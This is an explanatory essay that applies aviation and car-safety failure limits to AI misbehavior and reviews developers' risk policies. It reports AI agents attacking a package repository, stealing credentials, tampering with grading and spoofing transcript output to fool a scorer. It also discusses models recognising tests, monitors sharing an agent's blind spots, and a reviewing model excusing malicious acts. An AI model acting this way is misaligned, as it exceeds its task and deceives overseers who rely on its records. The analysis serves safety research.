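Using a frequency limit means assuming that dangerous conditions arise at some natural rate, but attackers look for those conditions on purpose. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to a certain request, someone who makes the request 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and 46,000 attempts raise this to 99 percent. An attacker can also try different wordings, which may change the probability by several powers of ten.

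Aviation avoids the problem by leaving sabotage out of its definition of external events. Separate industry standards cover airworthiness security, and the FAA lists several of them among its related documents. A similar division would work for AI, with a frequency limit for ordinary use and a separate requirement for how much effort an attack must take. Rabanser and colleagues make the same division, measuring reliability under natural variation and incidental faults but not under adversarial attacks.

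The division is harder to maintain when the system itself searches for gaps. A leaking fluid doesn't search, but the agents in July did something like it. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, tamper with the grading process, and find credentials that people had left exposed on the internet.

This makes a safeguard's average performance a poor guide. Suppose a barrier stops 99.9 percent of attempts to get past it. If 700 agents each try a different method, there is about an even chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents can communicate, the others can then use the method that worked, and the barrier will stop almost none of them.

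People disagree about whether to call this behavior intentional. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. METR later found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. For setting limits, whether a model keeps trying different routes to a goal matters more than whether it has intentions in the human sense. If it does keep trying, engineers should analyze its safeguards more like safeguards against an intruder than safeguards against a worn valve.

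### When a model recognizes a test

Unlike a pump on a test bench, a language model may detect from an artificial scenario that it is being tested, and it may behave differently as a result.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported on tests that gave OpenAI's reasoning models opportunities to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information. As training went on, the models mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made covert behavior less likely.

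The effect on a measured rate depends on how often the model recognizes the test. In the simplest case, a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use:

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

| Share of tests recognized | Real rate as a multiple of the measured rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

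At 20 percent, the error is smaller than the leeway the FAA allows in its calculations. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so the true share of tests it recognizes may be higher. That share may also be highest in tests of severe misbehavior, because it is hard to build a realistic scenario in which an agent could cause a disaster.

In the July incident, by contrast, agents behaved worse because they believed they were being graded. Many wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had obtained the flag in the intended way. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. In every case it saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Developers therefore cannot assume that tests always make a model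 look safer than it is.

Some of the tampering succeeded. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", which came from a different, hidden command. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries of this kind. METR found only small, obvious trials of tampering, but could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Aircraft engineers can usually assume that a faulty part will not alter the record of its failures, but a developer that counts misbehavior from an agent's records needs a copy that the agent cannot change.

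These problems make tests less informative, but not useless. Developers can build tests from real customers' tasks, compare the results with behavior after release, and read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognized the test. Reading the reasoning still worked in July, since the agents didn't seem to be trying to disguise it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning.

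### What does one deception reveal?

If a type of valve has failed 30 times in 30 million hours, one more failure raises its estimated failure rate by about 3 percent. A single deliberate deception by an AI model could raise a developer's estimate of how often the model will deceive by much more, because the deception might show that the model generally tends to deceive whenever that is useful.

#### The case for disqualifying acts

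Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model has such a disposition. A model that has it would deceive the tester in one test out of ten. A model without it might still do so occasionally, because it was confused or mistook the test for a role-playing exercise. The next table shows how a single deception should change the developer's estimate.

| How often a model without the disposition deceives | Chance that this model has the disposition |
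|---|---|
| One test in 10,000 | 91% |
| One test in 1,000 | 50% |
| One test in 100 | 9% |

If apparent deception rarely has an innocent explanation, a single case is strong evidence about how the model might behave in other situations, possibly including far more dangerous ones. A limit that allowed one deception in a million tasks would not account for that evidence.

Design errors in aviation partly resemble AI misbehavior. A worn valve is little evidence about other valves, but a design error affects every airplane of the type, as happened with MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. A model that has deceived its testers also gives them a reason to doubt its other test results, whereas the MCAS fault gave nobody a reason to doubt the brakes. The measurements behind every frequency limit depend on test results, and this is the best argument for treating deception differently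 from other misbehavior.

Events before the July attack also support taking early signs seriously, since someone who counted each early episode as just another minor violation would have underestimated what was coming. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behavior behind the breach emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, and failed to act on them.

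#### The case against

The table also shows the main argument against disqualifying a model after one act. If models without the disposition deceive in one test out of 100, a single deception leaves a 91 percent chance that the model doesn't have it. Nobody has a long enough record of advanced models with known dispositions to estimate these figures. The artificial situations that testers use to provoke deception probably also lead models without the disposition to deceive more often than they would in real work.

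An absolute rule also penalizes careful testing. A model that deceives once in a million tasks has a 63 percent chance of being caught in a million tests but only a 0.1 percent chance in a thousand. A developer that ran only the thousand tests would probably be allowed to release the same model. Developers might also become less willing to allow outside investigations. METR knew while writing its report that it might discourage companies from inviting independent investigators in future, and it says this affected some of its judgments about drafting and redaction.

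How much a fix would help depends on the cause of the misbehavior. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. If that training was at fault, correcting it might remove most of the danger, unless the agents would also have done much worse things to reach their goals. METR's investigation did not examine whether they would have. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine this after such incidents, and to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the planned fixes address the cause.

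A sensible compromise is to suspend use after certain acts rather than permanently rejecting the model. If a model deceives its overseers, alters records of its actions or disables monitoring, the developer would suspend the relevant use after the first confirmed case, however low the estimated rate. The developer could resume that use after finding the cause and showing that the correction works in new situations. The FAA similarly refuses to accept a calculated probability when experience indicates that the failure can occur. Suspension would also penalize careful testing less than permanent rejection, since a developer that found a problem could still fix it.

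### What would the single-failure rule demand?

The FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures may transfer to AI better than the frequency limits do. It would require that a model's misbehavior alone could not cause a catastrophe. The developer would assume that the model will do the worst thing it can during a task, whatever its measured misbehavior rate, and show that something else would prevent a catastrophe.

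Under this rule, nobody has to show that the model's misbehavior rate is low, so uncertainty about the rate matters less. But the developer has to define the failure broadly enough to include all copies of the model misbehaving together, even any used to check the others, because copies do not misbehave independently.

For an agent that manages a company's servers, the developer might keep backups that the agent cannot reach, limit how many machines it can change in an hour, and require a person to approve any irreversible command. Each measure has to work even when the agent is trying to get around it.

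The rule is much harder to apply when a model's words alone can do the damage. If a model gives someone instructions for making a weapon, that person's conduct may be the only remaining safeguard against a catastrophe, and engineers can't count on it. The developer would need a system that checks the answer before the user sees it, or would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

#### When the safeguard has the same weakness

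The FAA also requires that no common cause disable both a part and whatever is supposed to contain its failure. OpenAI's test environment did not meet that standard in July. The package repository was meant to supply software to isolated agents, but the agents could attack the repository, and by July 13 they had obtained administrator credentials for it.

OpenAI had also switched off its cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests and actions, to run the evaluation. OpenAI (2026) says its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although its investigation did not set out to assess this. Even if both are right, a system that is safe only with its classifiers on needs something else to contain it when they are off.

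Many proposed safeguards are AI models that watch for bad actions. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, and a monitor misses 1 percent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through in one task out of a million. But if the agent acts dangerously because it misjudges the situation, a monitor built on a similar model may misjudge it in the same way. If that happens in half of these cases, a dangerous action gets through in one task out of 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

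Two models can share weaknesses if developers trained them on much of the same data, rewarded them for the same kinds of answers, or built them from the same earlier model. A message that leads the agent to do something harmful may then also lead the monitor to approve the action.

METR encountered this problem in its own investigation. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewing model did not clearly describe this as malicious or deceptive. When asked to check the review, another copy of the model responded that it may have made the behavior sound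 too concerning, because the other agents on the board had approved the behavior.

The investigators saw no specific case in which the reviewing model lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also thought the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI assistance, so excluding all similar models from safety work would delay or prevent investigations like this one.

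A developer can get better evidence by testing the monitor on dangerous actions by the agent it will supervise, rather than on a general collection of examples. The fraction of actions the monitor misses then reflects any blind spots the two models share, as long as the test covers the relevant situations. A monitor from another company may be more independent, but its independence also needs testing, because companies use similar data and methods. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

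To meet the illustrative limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ catastrophes per task, a developer might need safeguards that are highly independent. If a model attempts a catastrophic act once in a million tasks, its safeguards can let through at most one in 20 million of those attempts. Two safeguards that each miss one attempt in 4,500 would be enough if they fail independently. But if a shared weakness defeats both in one attempt out of 1,000, the rate of catastrophes is 10⁻⁹ per task, 20,000 times the limit. A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely change that rate.

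## What happened when machine learning in aircraft and cars met numerical limits?

A learned component is software whose behavior comes mostly from training data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Engineers have derived test requirements for such components from aviation's frequency limits, but mainly for failures in the milder severity classes. The European Union has suggested a limit on total deaths per hour for automated cars. Developers disagree about how to show that a vehicle is safe enough.

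### From a flight-hour limit to a miss rate per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyzes a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a "No Entry" sign. A forward-facing camera sends images to a neural network that recognizes the signs, and ordinary software uses the network's output to decide whether a sign is there.

A failure to warn is a minor failure condition because pilots also watch for the signs, so its limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allocates a share of this limit, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to the sign detector. Pai assumes four-hour flights with an average of two signs each and therefore halves that share to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

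At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the airplane travels about 66 meters while the pilot takes three seconds to react and then brakes hard, so the system must confirm a sign before the airplane gets that close. If the network first detects the sign from 85 meters away, that leaves a little over a second, enough time to examine 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the system fails if the network misses it in seven or more.

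If p is the probability of missing the sign in one image, and the misses are independent, the probability of failing to confirm the sign is

P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.

| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
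| 12.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 20% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 20 |

Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10 percent in testing, below the 12.4 percent that would just meet the limit. By this calculation, a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can be part of a system that misses only one sign in 20,000.

The test needs enough images to distinguish 10 percent from 12.4 percent. Pai calculates the number with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

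n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here n is the number of images, ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured miss rate, and δ is the highest allowed probability of a larger error. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the two rates, and δ to 0.001. The test then needs 26,393 independent images, and halving ε would quadruple that number. Because the inequality holds for any distribution of images, it is pessimistic, and Pai notes that other methods could justify a smaller test.

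The allowed miss rate also depends on the formula. When five detections are enough to confirm a sign, Pai's formula allows a miss rate of about 17.7 percent. An earlier analysis of the same system used the Poisson distribution, which is less exact, and allowed 19 percent.

### Twelve images of the same sign

The 12 images show one sign from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so a network that misses it in one image will probably miss it in the next. If low sun hides one sign in a thousand in all 12 images, the system will miss signs at a rate of at least 10⁻³, five times the limit, even if the network meets the 10 percent requirement. In the extreme case, the network either finds a sign in every image or misses it in every image. A 10 percent miss rate per image would then mean missing 10 percent of signs, 500 times the limit.

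Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but defends assuming independence as a way to set requirements, which engineers must later verify on realistic, correlated images. This is reasonable, but it leaves verification, the harder part, for later. By the rule of three, showing that the system misses fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs takes about 15,000 separate approaches without a miss, and a test on 26,393 unrelated images can't replace them.

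According to the formula, a miss rate of 2 percent per image would be enough to keep the probability of missing a sign below 10⁻⁹, aviation's strictest limit, if misses were independent. A good network might well achieve 2 percent, but confirming that the probability is below 10⁻⁹ would take three billion approaches.

Pai also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else in view resembles a sign, and that the data arrive uncorrupted. The analysis leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

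In 2023 Fenn, Pai and colleagues reported that no broadly accepted technique existed for determining the failure rates of learned components. Pai's later method calculates the failure rate a component must meet, which is easier than showing that the component meets it.

### Estimating failures across landing conditions

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) estimates how often a finished network fails. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The network in the paper's example finds the runway in camera images during landing. In the paper's illustrative hazard assessment, failing to detect the runway is a major failure condition with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach.

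The method treats the network as a black box. Engineers first define its operational design domain, the conditions it should work in and how common each one is. The example uses only two conditions, the angle of descent (usually close to three degrees) and the distance to the runway (up to four nautical miles). An algorithm then chooses which simulated approaches to test, looking for the boundary between conditions where the network succeeds and those where it fails. It fits a simpler model to the results and uses it to estimate how likely the network is to fail over the whole domain.

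To illustrate what a developer could do about a failing result, the researchers stopped the algorithm early, after 33 rounds. The estimated failure rate was then 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the limit. The developer could improve the network or, in this example, meet the limit without retraining by using the network only within two nautical miles of the runway. The airplane would then need other guidance until it got that close.

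An estimate of this kind is only as accurate as the simulator and the description of the domain. If engineers leave out fog, the estimate won't include the failures that fog would cause. Durand and colleagues therefore want developers to validate simulators with flight tests. Their own 3,488 real test images come from only nine flights, so many of them probably show similar conditions.

An airline could check the 10⁻⁴ limit directly by recording about 30,000 approaches without a failure on its regular flights. Xwing's cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week, so it could collect that many in about 17 months if it recorded one approach per flight.

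### What regulators accept

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Under the guidance, such a system should be no riskier than an equivalent traditional one. When a safety assessment uses numbers, the developer must use performance measurements to estimate conservatively how likely each kind of failure is. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further research.

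The guidance initially excludes learned components from development assurance levels A and B, the levels for software that could cause a catastrophic or hazardous failure. That leaves levels C and D, where the worst failure would be major or minor. Xwing's runway detector is at level C, and the sign detector's failures are minor, so both are permitted. EASA said it excluded the higher levels because it had limited operational experience and because there were no accepted ways to meet some of its most demanding objectives. It said it would revisit the restriction as experience grew.

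EASA is now writing rules based on this work. It published its first proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to separate areas of aviation. In June, EASA extended its guidance to more autonomous systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

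The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. It favors introducing AI in steps. Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been preparing a joint standard on machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. Their work was still unpublished when Pai wrote in July 2025.

#### A catastrophic case

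The FAA also sponsored *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, in which Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) analyze a hypothetical system that keeps an airplane on the runway's center line after touchdown. They assume level A, the most severe class, because a failure could be catastrophic. The report is not FAA policy, so it does not permit learned components at level A.

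The system has three cameras, each connected to its own neural network, and a flight management system that combines the results. The researchers build a structured argument that the system's requirements describe what people need it to do (intent), that it meets those requirements (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). They use this argument instead of calculating a failure rate for the networks.

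The report's measurements suggest that the three networks might not fail independently. The researchers used a publicly available network trained on simulated images of one runway in different conditions. Its average squared error was more than four times as high at night as in any daytime condition. If each of the three cameras feeds a copy of this network, darkness makes all three copies less accurate at once. Another version, trained only on morning images, had an error about 45 times as high at night as in the morning.

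### How much an independent monitor can help

If a learned component isn't reliable enough for a role where failure would be severe, a separate monitor might catch its mistakes. EASA suggests checking the component's output in real time and switching to a traditional backup when the check finds a problem. It also expects developers to detect inputs outside the conditions the component was designed for.

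Fenn and colleagues examine whether a level A monitor and backup could make a level C learned component acceptable in a level A system. Current practice would set three conditions:

- The learned component has to reach at least level C by itself.
- The monitor has to detect all of the component's failure conditions, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the component may cause the monitor to fail.

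The researchers think engineers could meet the third condition by isolating the monitor, but they are unsure whether anyone can meet the first two. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned components, so they have the original problem too. If the developer chose machine learning because it outperforms conventional software, a conventional backup will probably perform worse. Switching between the two can also create a hazard.

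Monitoring is easier when ordinary software can detect a wrong answer. Xwing's monitor checks whether the network's confidence is high, whether the four corners it found could belong to a runway, whether the runway is the expected one, and whether the airplane's estimated position has suddenly jumped. Other software can compare that position with satellite and radio guidance. These checks would not catch every error, and they depend on runways having known shapes and locations. A monitor for an AI agent that negotiates contracts would have far fewer such facts to check against.

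### Cars: a limit on total deaths

Road crashes are common enough that regulators can compare automated vehicles with human drivers. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. The version adopted in 2022 bases this figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

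Unlike aviation's limits, this criterion applies to deaths from all failures together. It is hard to verify before vehicles go on sale. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about eight years to accumulate those hours.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways, requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, rather than setting a maximum death rate. Its guidance includes a model of a competent, careful driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognizing a danger. Testers can compare a vehicle with this driver in one scenario at a time. The results show how the vehicle handles those scenarios, but not how often it will crash in ordinary traffic.

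#### Mobileye's case against proof by mileage

Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argued for a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua put the death rate for human driving at about 10⁻⁶ per hour and argued that society would accept machines only if they were about a thousand times safer. They cited airbags and aviation as precedents.

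They rejected mileage as a way to prove this. Collecting a billion hours of driving would mean covering about 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again whenever they changed the software. Simulation would not solve the problem, because someone would have to show that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

Their alternative treats driving decisions and sensing separately. For decisions, they propose formal rules, such as a minimum following distance calculated from both cars' speeds, braking ability and reaction time. A car that follows the rules should never cause a crash if its sensors are right and other drivers stay within the assumed bounds.

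One proposal for self-driving cars is to combine sensing systems that fail almost independently. Suppose a camera system and a radar-based system each make a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both systems will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers could check each system in roughly 100,000 hours of driving, far less than they would need to test the combined system directly. But the method assumes independence, as aviation's calculation for two pumps does, and a rare event that confuses both systems could account for most of the risk.

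The target is also questionable. If automated cars were ten times safer than human drivers, replacing all human driving would prevent about 90 percent of road deaths, but a strict limit of 10⁻⁹ would prohibit the change. Comparing automated cars with human drivers reveals these preventable deaths, but aviation's limits don't include a comparison with an alternative.

#### Waymo's comparison by severity

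Waymo, which operates taxis without human drivers, compares its crash rate with a human benchmark separately for different outcomes, including any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or worse. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles of driving through January 2025 and found that crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85 percent less frequent than in the human benchmark.

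This is strong evidence about serious injuries, although it depends on a fair benchmark, because crash rates vary between cities and police never hear about some minor crashes. The distance was too short to reach a conclusion about deaths. About 1.26 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2023, and at that rate we would expect less than one death in 56.7 million miles. A fleet would need to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below that average.

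A company that reports each severity separately can present evidence on common injuries long before it has enough data on deaths. But a low rate of minor injuries does not guarantee a low rate of deaths, since the two can have different causes. For example, a car could reliably avoid slow collisions in traffic and still sometimes fail to detect a pedestrian on a fast road at night.

### What made the numbers workable

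The aircraft and car examples share several features that make failure rates easier to define and measure, but a general-purpose AI agent lacks most of them.

| Feature | In aircraft and cars | In a general-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded task | Find a sign or a runway, or drive passengers | Do whatever customers ask |
| A defined operating domain | Particular airports, cities and weather | Any mix of tools, files and websites |
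| A natural exposure unit | An approach, an hour or a mile | A task may take seconds or days |
| A human baseline | Decades of accident records | Few records of comparable mistakes by employees |
| Countable harm | Missed signs, injuries and deaths | Some harm is hidden, delayed or hard to classify |

The defined domain helps with training as well as testing. Durand and colleagues propose training the runway detector on all 65 airports where Xwing operated. Engineers usually try to prevent a network from fitting its training examples too closely, but here a close fit is useful because the detector will be used on the same runways. An AI agent's developer can't train it this way, because they can't collect every document and website that customers will use.

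The aviation networks are also simpler in a way the table doesn't show. The sign detector has no memory, so it always gives the same answer for the same image, regardless of earlier images. An agent's next action can depend on everything it has read during a task. The aviation work has mostly avoided systems that are harder to analyze. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), for instance, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues considered only techniques in which a system learns from labeled examples and finishes learning before it enters service. They regarded this as a reasonable first step.

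A company can restore many of the missing features by giving an agent a narrower job. Suppose an airline uses an agent only to issue refunds. Each refund is an exposure unit, auditors can count the wrong ones, and the airline can calculate its employees' error rate from its records for comparison. If employees got one refund in 500 wrong, about 1,500 varied refunds without an error would show that the agent's error rate was lower.

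That result would cover only mistakes in refunds. A runway detector only estimates the runway's position, whereas an agent that issues refunds may also be able to read customer records, send messages or run code. The airline would have to remove those abilities, or test them separately, before the refund error rate could describe most of the agent's risk.

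## Do AI developers and regulators set such limits now?

AI developers mostly do not state how often their systems may misbehave. An airline could set a maximum error rate for an agent that only issues refunds, but the major developers' published safety policies cover general-purpose models and far more severe harms. These policies mainly describe abilities that call for extra safeguards, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The European Union and California require developers to explain how they manage severe risks, but a developer can follow the EU's rules without giving any probabilities.

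The companies' own promises give them the same freedom. Koessler and colleagues report that 16 companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. The agreement let them define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which it is used.

### The case for limits on risk

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, want developers to set risk thresholds as well as capability thresholds. They cite aviation's one-in-a-billion limit as a precedent. Capability thresholds are easier to apply, because developers can test what a model can do. But the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A company that ignores these factors may restrict a model that would do little harm.

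A risk threshold applies to the harm itself, so a company can use one unit, such as expected deaths, to hold dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. A regulator can also impose a risk threshold without prescribing particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date.

The most persuasive argument for setting a limit in advance is that a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. A company that has already committed to a limit cannot do this openly, though it gains an incentive to produce a low estimate of the risk.

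Low estimates would be easy to produce, because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. AI has caused few large accidents to learn from, and the relevant information is divided. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about hostile groups and society's weak points. To make the estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate each step toward a disaster.

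Someone also has to choose the acceptable level, and other industries largely disagree on it. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British authorities accept a likelihood of 10⁻⁶ per year in the transport of dangerous substances. Swiss authorities accept only 10⁻¹¹ for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter. A developer could therefore find an existing limit that almost any model would meet.

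#### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where capability thresholds should be. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a company decides that its model may cause at most one additional major attack on a power grid every 100 years, or 0.01 per year. It estimates that 50 groups a year attempt such an attack and that a tenth of them would use the model. If the model raises each of those groups' chance of success by x, then

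additional attacks per year = 50 × 0.1 × x = 5x

The company can therefore accept an x of at most 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. It must then work out which hacking abilities would help attackers that much, and those abilities become the capability threshold. If safeguards kept 90 percent of the groups from using the model, the company could accept an x of 2 percentage points.

The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If 500 groups attempt an attack each year instead of 50, the same model causes ten times as many additional attacks. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company that exceeds a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This is much weaker than aviation's pass-or-fail limits, but a strict limit would do little good if the estimates could easily be wrong by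 a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues would rely more on risk thresholds as estimates improve.

### How twelve companies described their risk tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for explicit limits of this kind in the policies of 12 companies. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for firm and specific commitments. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

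Scores for defining a risk tolerance were especially low. Meta had the highest, at 22 percent, followed by OpenAI at 16 percent and xAI at 13 percent. Most companies at least partly described the outcomes they wanted to prevent, but none expressed its tolerance as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI, for instance, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept.

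A limit needs both a severity and a probability, though it doesn't have to multiply them. Aviation instead sets a maximum frequency for each severity class. Every widely used model has some chance of contributing to a disaster, so a company that names a disaster but gives no maximum probability for it hasn't stated which models it would refuse to release.

Stelling and colleagues also looked for numerical limits on how well safeguards must work, such as a requirement that jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training) succeed less than 1 percent of the time. No company scored above 10 percent on this criterion. Such a limit would resemble an entry in the illustrative table of AI misbehaviors, because testers can count the successes. By the rule of three, about 300 varied attempts without a success would demonstrate it, but only for the kinds of attack tried.

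The scores rate companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a company with careful internal practices would do badly if its policy were vague. A policy with a precise threshold could also score well even if the threshold were very lax. SaferAI, moreover, helped write the policy of G42, which came third. These are good reasons not to take the rankings too seriously, but the finding that stated probabilities are absent depends much less on the graders' judgment.

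### What the newer policies changed

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, comes closer to combining severity and probability. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures.

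OpenAI does not set a maximum probability for what it considers "acceptable". It assigns models to risk tiers that mostly describe capabilities. For loss of control, the second of three tiers includes a model that can reliably evade detection across many kinds of tests. Suppose two models have this ability, but one tries to evade monitoring in one task out of 100 and the other in one out of a million. They would be in the same tier, although the first would cause 10,000 times as many incidents if their attempts succeeded equally often.

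Tiers set this way let a developer add safeguards as soon as a model could evade monitoring, without having to trust an estimate of how often it would try. But the tiers give no guidance on how much misbehavior is tolerable once those safeguards are in place. OpenAI also describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework when it adopted the new policy. It calls the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and wrote the new policy to show how its practices fit legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The company therefore has two definitions of severe harm, one that starts just above 50 deaths and another that starts in the thousands.

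When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk and kept only "high" and "critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also added research categories for models that might conceal their capabilities, evade safeguards or prevent shutdown. The critic ailabwatch considered the revision clearly better than the original but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*).

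#### Anthropic

Anthropic moved further from a fixed limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the safeguards needed at each capability level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally.

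Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, attributes the change to competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

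The policy defines catastrophic risk in words, with existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. To address the risk from misaligned AI in important roles, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The argument can include evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users, as well as monitoring, access restrictions, and tests showing that the models could not carry out such sabotage unnoticed.

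Anthropic therefore treats a model's propensities as evidence but sets no maximum for them. Some of its thresholds for automated AI research are numerical. One is a doubling of the rate of progress, and another is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A similar figure for sabotage would be harder to choose, because the acceptable rate depends on what the model can access and what would stop it.

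The policy also requires Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The reports could give outsiders more information than a list of capability thresholds. But a company that weighs risks against benefits each time can accept a risk this year that it would have rejected last year, which a fixed limit is supposed to prevent.

#### Google DeepMind

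In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Google DeepMind's thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the company defined neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". It described its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and said it had not tied them to explicit criteria for accepting risk. This caution is understandable because developers understand misalignment less well than misuse, but it left the policy with no acceptance standard for the kind of behavior that a propensity-based red line would cover.

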